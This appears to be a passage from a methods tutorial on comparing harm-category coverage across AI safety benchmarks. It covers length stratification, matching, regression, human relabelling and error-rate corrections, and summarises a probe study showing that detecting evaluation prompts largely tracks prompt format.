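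Stratification works poorly if the bands are too wide. With a single band for everything above 700 characters, an analyst would compare 750-character prompts with 5,000-character ones. Liu and Shu used narrower bands for their placebo, with the longest text in each only about 1.4 times as long as the shortest. But narrow bands contain fewer prompts, so a few prompts can carry a lot of weight. The margin of error is about 2 points for A's overall share but about 4.5 points for its equally weighted share, because equal weighting puts half the weight on 100 long prompts.

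#### When the lengths barely overlap

No weighting can help if one benchmark has almost no prompts of the other's length. Statisticians call the missing condition *overlap*. *Text and Causal Inference*, a review of methods that use text to remove confounding, gives the formal version (*Text and Causal Inference* (2020)). Applied to benchmarks, it says that a prompt of any given length must have some chance of coming from either one:

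0 < P(benchmark B | length) < 1.

The five-benchmark comparison by Bennion and colleagues may not meet this condition, because two of its benchmarks have much longer prompts than the other three. An analyst would have to count how many prompts fall between the two groups' typical lengths, since that can't be determined from the medians.

Suppose two benchmarks have 1,000 prompts each, but only 50 from each fall in the range of lengths they share. If 10% of each 50 concern privacy, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points for each benchmark and 12 for the difference between them. Even if the result were precise, it would apply to only 5% of each benchmark.

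One option Cai and colleagues discuss is to keep a value only if it is common enough in both datasets, for example if the smaller share is at least a tenth of the larger. The cut-off is arbitrary, so the analyst should try several and report how much of each benchmark remains. If almost nothing remains, the analyst can't adjust for length but can still use human labels, because people can read a sample from each benchmark whether or not the lengths overlap.

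### Matching, regression and balancing

*Matching* pairs each prompt in A with a prompt of nearly the same length in B and drops any that have no partner within a set distance. The analyst can check the result with the standardised difference,

d = (mean in A − mean in B) / standard deviation in A,

calculated on the logarithm of length. It should be close to zero after matching.

Matching can cover style as well as length. *Matching with Text Data* (2018) suggests that researchers who know in advance which features matter can record them and use ordinary matching. For safety benchmarks, they might record whether each prompt is a question, includes role-play or contains a pasted document. Matching on style has the same risk of over-adjustment as matching on length, since some harms require a document.

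Matching on whole embeddings is riskier in a coverage study. An embedding also represents the harm, so matched prompts would tend to share a harm, which would remove the difference the analyst wants to measure. Matching on embeddings also reduces the overlap between groups. In a simulation in *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation* (2025), two groups overlapped well on the single factor that mattered but separated when the researchers described them with proxy variables. *Matching with Text Data* recommends having people check whether automated matching has controlled for the most important features.

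*Regression* keeps all the prompts and estimates the effect of length with an equation such as

log(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁ × B + β₂ × log(length).

P is the probability that the tool marks a prompt as privacy, and B is 1 for prompts from benchmark B and 0 for the rest. β₁ describes the difference between benchmarks for prompts of equal length. On the logarithmic scale, an increase from 50 to 100 characters counts the same as one from 500 to 1,000. Even a crude adjustment for length can reveal a problem. When Liu and Shu added average comment length and its interaction with political group to their Reddit analysis, the estimated difference between the groups fell from 0.0089 to 0.0024.

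Regression depends on the equation having the right shape. If privacy prompts are common among very short and very long prompts but rare in between, a straight line in log length will miss the pattern. Regression also produces an estimate when the benchmarks' prompt lengths don't overlap, by extending the line to lengths at which one benchmark has no prompts, without a warning in the output.

The coefficient β₁ is also hard to interpret because it describes odds. Smit and colleagues note that adjusting for a variable can change an odds ratio even if the variable is not a confounder, a mediator or a collider. A safer approach is to predict every prompt's probability twice, once as if it came from A and once as if from B, and compare the two averages.

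#### Balancing toxicity data by length

Dataset builders can also balance their datasets by adding items. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, did this for a classifier that detects toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages. The classifier gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". One reason was that "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic training comments but in only 0.5% of all comments.

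Toxic comments also tended to be short, and the classifier was sensitive to length. Dixon and colleagues therefore added harmless text from Wikipedia articles for the most affected identity terms. Within each length band, they added enough to bring each term's balance of toxic and non-toxic comments into line with the whole dataset's. This took 4,620 additions to a dataset of 127,820 comments.

The total difference between the terms' false-positive rates fell by 29%, with almost no change in overall accuracy. As a control, Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 random items from Wikipedia articles, and the difference rose by 5%. The improvement therefore didn't come simply from having more data or from the articles' encyclopaedic style. Dixon and colleagues call balancing by length "especially important", but they report no version that balanced the terms without regard to length, so the contribution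 of length balancing is unknown.

### Tests that shorten or swap prompts

A truncation test shows whether the tool's output changes with length when the request stays the same. Since cutting every prompt after a fixed number of words would remove the request from many jailbreaks, a person should first mark the words that contain it. The analyst can then:

1. draw a sample of long prompts from each benchmark;
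2. write shorter versions that keep the marked request and drop some of the surrounding text;
3. run both versions through the tool, keeping the original clusters fixed;
4. count how many prompts change category.

The clusters have to stay fixed because reclustering could itself move the boundaries. This test can mislead when the deleted text is part of the harm, as in the long prompt about the ex-wife's address, so people should also label both versions.

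The length-only placebo that Liu and Shu ran on Reddit comments also works for counts of harms. The analyst replaces each prompt with a random one from the same length band, drawn from any of the benchmarks, and keeps the replacement's category label. The analyst then recounts the categories in each benchmark and repeats the process many times. The average gap between the benchmarks' counts reflects only their prompt lengths.

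For A and B, the placebo reproduces the whole gap whether the tool is faulty or accurate, so, like stratification, it can't separate errors from content.

The placebo is also unreliable when the benchmarks' prompt lengths barely overlap. If every prompt over 700 characters comes from B, B's long prompts can only be replaced by other prompts from B. The placebo data will then retain B's subject matter and reproduce the gap even if length didn't cause it. Drawing replacements equally from each benchmark prevents this, but only in length bands where both have prompts.

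### Relabelling the prompts and checking the labels

The benchmark makers' labels are a poor basis for comparison, since some describe a prompt alone and others describe it together with a response. The analyst should choose one taxonomy, set aside the original labels and responses, shuffle the prompts from all the benchmarks together, and label each prompt from its text. The analyst should also use a single rule for counting prompts that involve several harms.

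A language model can label the whole collection while people label a sample. Even if the same model labels every prompt, its error rate may differ between benchmarks. If it treats every mention of a customer as a privacy issue, for example, relabelling will repeat the problem in the faulty-tool example. A taxonomy with five detailed privacy categories and a single vague one for fraud may also favour the benchmark it was designed for.

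The human labels can also correct the tool's figures. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use this formula:

true share = (reported share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

*Sensitivity* is the proportion of real privacy prompts that the tool marks, and *specificity* is the proportion of other prompts that it leaves unmarked. Lee and colleagues apply the formula to language models that grade answers, but the same arithmetic applies here. For the faulty tool's long prompts, the formula gives (0.28 + 0.80 − 1) / (1 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.10, which is correct.

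The error rates must come from prompts like those being corrected. If the analyst pools the human labels from both benchmarks and all lengths, specificity is about 0.90. The corrected shares are then 3.7% for A and 16.3% for B, which is a wider gap than before the correction, even though the gap should be zero.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two language models on biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the LLM judges were much worse at grading Gemma's answers. A correction that assumed equal error rates for both models put Gemma 22 points behind with one judge and 33 points behind with the other. Fiedler compared models, but a tool whose errors depend on prompt length creates the same problem when comparing benchmarks. The analyst should therefore estimate error rates separately for each benchmark and length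 band.

#### How many prompts people need to read

The formula may not be worth using with a tool this inaccurate. If people label 200 randomly chosen long prompts from B, the corrected share has a margin of error of about 8 points, while the share they find by labeling alone has a margin of about 4.

It is more efficient to read 100 prompts that the tool marked as privacy and 100 that it didn't. The analyst then multiplies the share of privacy prompts found in each group by that group's share of the total and adds the results. For the faulty tool's long prompts, this is (0.28 × 0.36) + (0.72 × 0) = 0.10. The margin of error from the marked prompts is under 3 percentage points. The unmarked prompts add some uncertainty, because finding no privacy prompts among 100 is still compatible with a true rate of about 3%.

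Fiedler's most reliable method also starts from the human labels:

estimate = human share + λ × (tool's share overall − tool's share in the labelled sample).

The value of λ depends on the tool's accuracy and approaches zero when the tool is little better than chance. The estimate then relies almost entirely on the people. In the biology comparison, this method got the direction of the difference right, but three of its four confidence intervals did not contain the true difference.

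### What remains when the lengths are equal

Prompts of equal length can still differ in style. After matching the benchmarks on length, an analyst can check for this with a classifier that predicts which benchmark each prompt came from. Assuming equal numbers of prompts from A and B, length alone would identify a prompt's source 85% of the time before matching, and this should fall to 50% afterward. If a classifier that uses the text still does much better than 50%, the benchmarks differ in something besides length.

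If the test includes only prompts that people have labelled as privacy-related, a different mix of harms can't explain the result, though finer differences in subject still could. Fomin recommends this kind of classifier as a sanity check when choosing datasets. Removing the information the classifier used made Fomin's own probes slightly worse, so it isn't a dependable fix.

#### A design that crosses format with content

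In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) controlled for both length and format. *Evaluation awareness* is a language model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. Earlier researchers looked for it by training probes to distinguish benchmark questions from users' prompts. But benchmark questions also look different, often with a list of answer options, so a probe could tell them apart by layout alone.

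Devbunova began by matching benchmark questions and user prompts by length. The benchmark questions, from three sets of exam questions and maths problems, had a median length of 248 characters, compared with 113 for the user prompts, which came from a collection of ChatGPT conversations. Devbunova divided the benchmark questions into 30 bins by length and drew the same number of user prompts for each bin, which left 1,076 prompts of each type.

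Devbunova then crossed context (evaluation or ordinary use) with format (benchmark or casual). A language model rewrote users' prompts as multiple-choice questions or word problems to provide ordinary use in benchmark format, and opening lines from a dialogue test served as casual evaluation prompts. Devbunova trained one probe on only the benchmark questions and casual user prompts, as in earlier work, and another on all four sets, so that format no longer predicted context. The table shows how many prompts each probe classified as evaluation.

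| Prompts | Probe trained on two sets | Probe trained on four sets |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation, benchmark format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Evaluation, casual format | 0% | 100% |
| Ordinary use, casual format | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary use, benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

Even with length matched, the probe trained the usual way misclassified 94.5% of the reformatted user prompts. It had evidently learned to recognise the format. Rewriting user prompts in an academic tone, without changing their layout, had almost no effect. Training on all four sets cut the error to 7.2%.

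A flaw in the rewriting nearly hid part of this result. The language model had filled in an answer in some of the rewritten prompts, and the probe misclassified only 55–70% of the multiple-choice versions until Devbunova removed these answers. Anyone who rewrites prompts for a similar test should check for text the model has added.

We can't conclude from the 7.2% that the better probe recognised evaluation. Its test prompts came from the same four sets as its training prompts, so it may have learned to recognise the dialogue test, whose opening lines were also shorter than the other prompts. Neither probe classified any of 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench as evaluation, although both are benchmarks. Devbunova used only one language model. The study also reports no results without length matching, so we know that matching was insufficient but can't tell how much it helped.

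An analyst could vary harm and style independently by writing a privacy request and a fraud request, each as both a one-line question and an office scenario. If a tool that groups prompts puts the two questions together and the two scenarios together, it is sorting by style. People would need to check that each rewritten prompt still involves the same harm.

### A procedure for comparing harm coverage

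The human labels come before the length adjustments here, because the adjustments are hard to interpret without them.

1. Choose the question and draw the causal diagram. Report whether length is a confound, a mediator or part of the construct, and why. If the question is about safety scores, plan to cross the prompt sets with the scorers, as Khan and Hadfield-Menell did.
2. Clean every benchmark by the same rules. Report the number of prompts that each rule removed from each benchmark, and the median, quartiles and maximum of the remaining lengths.
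3. Sort the prompts into length bands. Report the number from each benchmark in each band, and identify the bands that have too few to compare.
4. Relabel every prompt from its text under one taxonomy. Report the definitions, the labeller, its instructions and the rule for prompts with several harms.
5. Have at least two people label a sample from each benchmark and band without knowing the source. Report the sample sizes, how often the readers agreed, and the tool's sensitivity and specificity in each band. Reading 200 prompts from each of two bands in two benchmarks would take each person about 13 hours at a minute per prompt.
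6. Calculate each benchmark's overall share of each harm from the checked labels. Report it with a margin of error, next to the tool's uncorrected figure and without adjusting for length.
7. Compare the benchmarks within length bands and run the placebo. Report the weights and the gap before and after adjustment. If people confirmed the tool's labels in every band, treat a gap that vanishes as a real difference in coverage that accompanies length. If they found more errors among long prompts, work out how much of the gap those errors explain.
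8. Test for style by naming the sources of length-matched prompts about the same harm, and by crossing harm with style in a rewritten sample. Report the classifier's accuracy next to the accuracy of guessing, and the share of rewritten prompts that changed category.
9. Repeat the analysis with another encoder, different bands and a different number of clusters. Report all the results, including any that disagree. If the tool's labels turn out to be poor, follow Fiedler's advice and make a weaker claim instead of choosing the method that gives the most favourable estimate.
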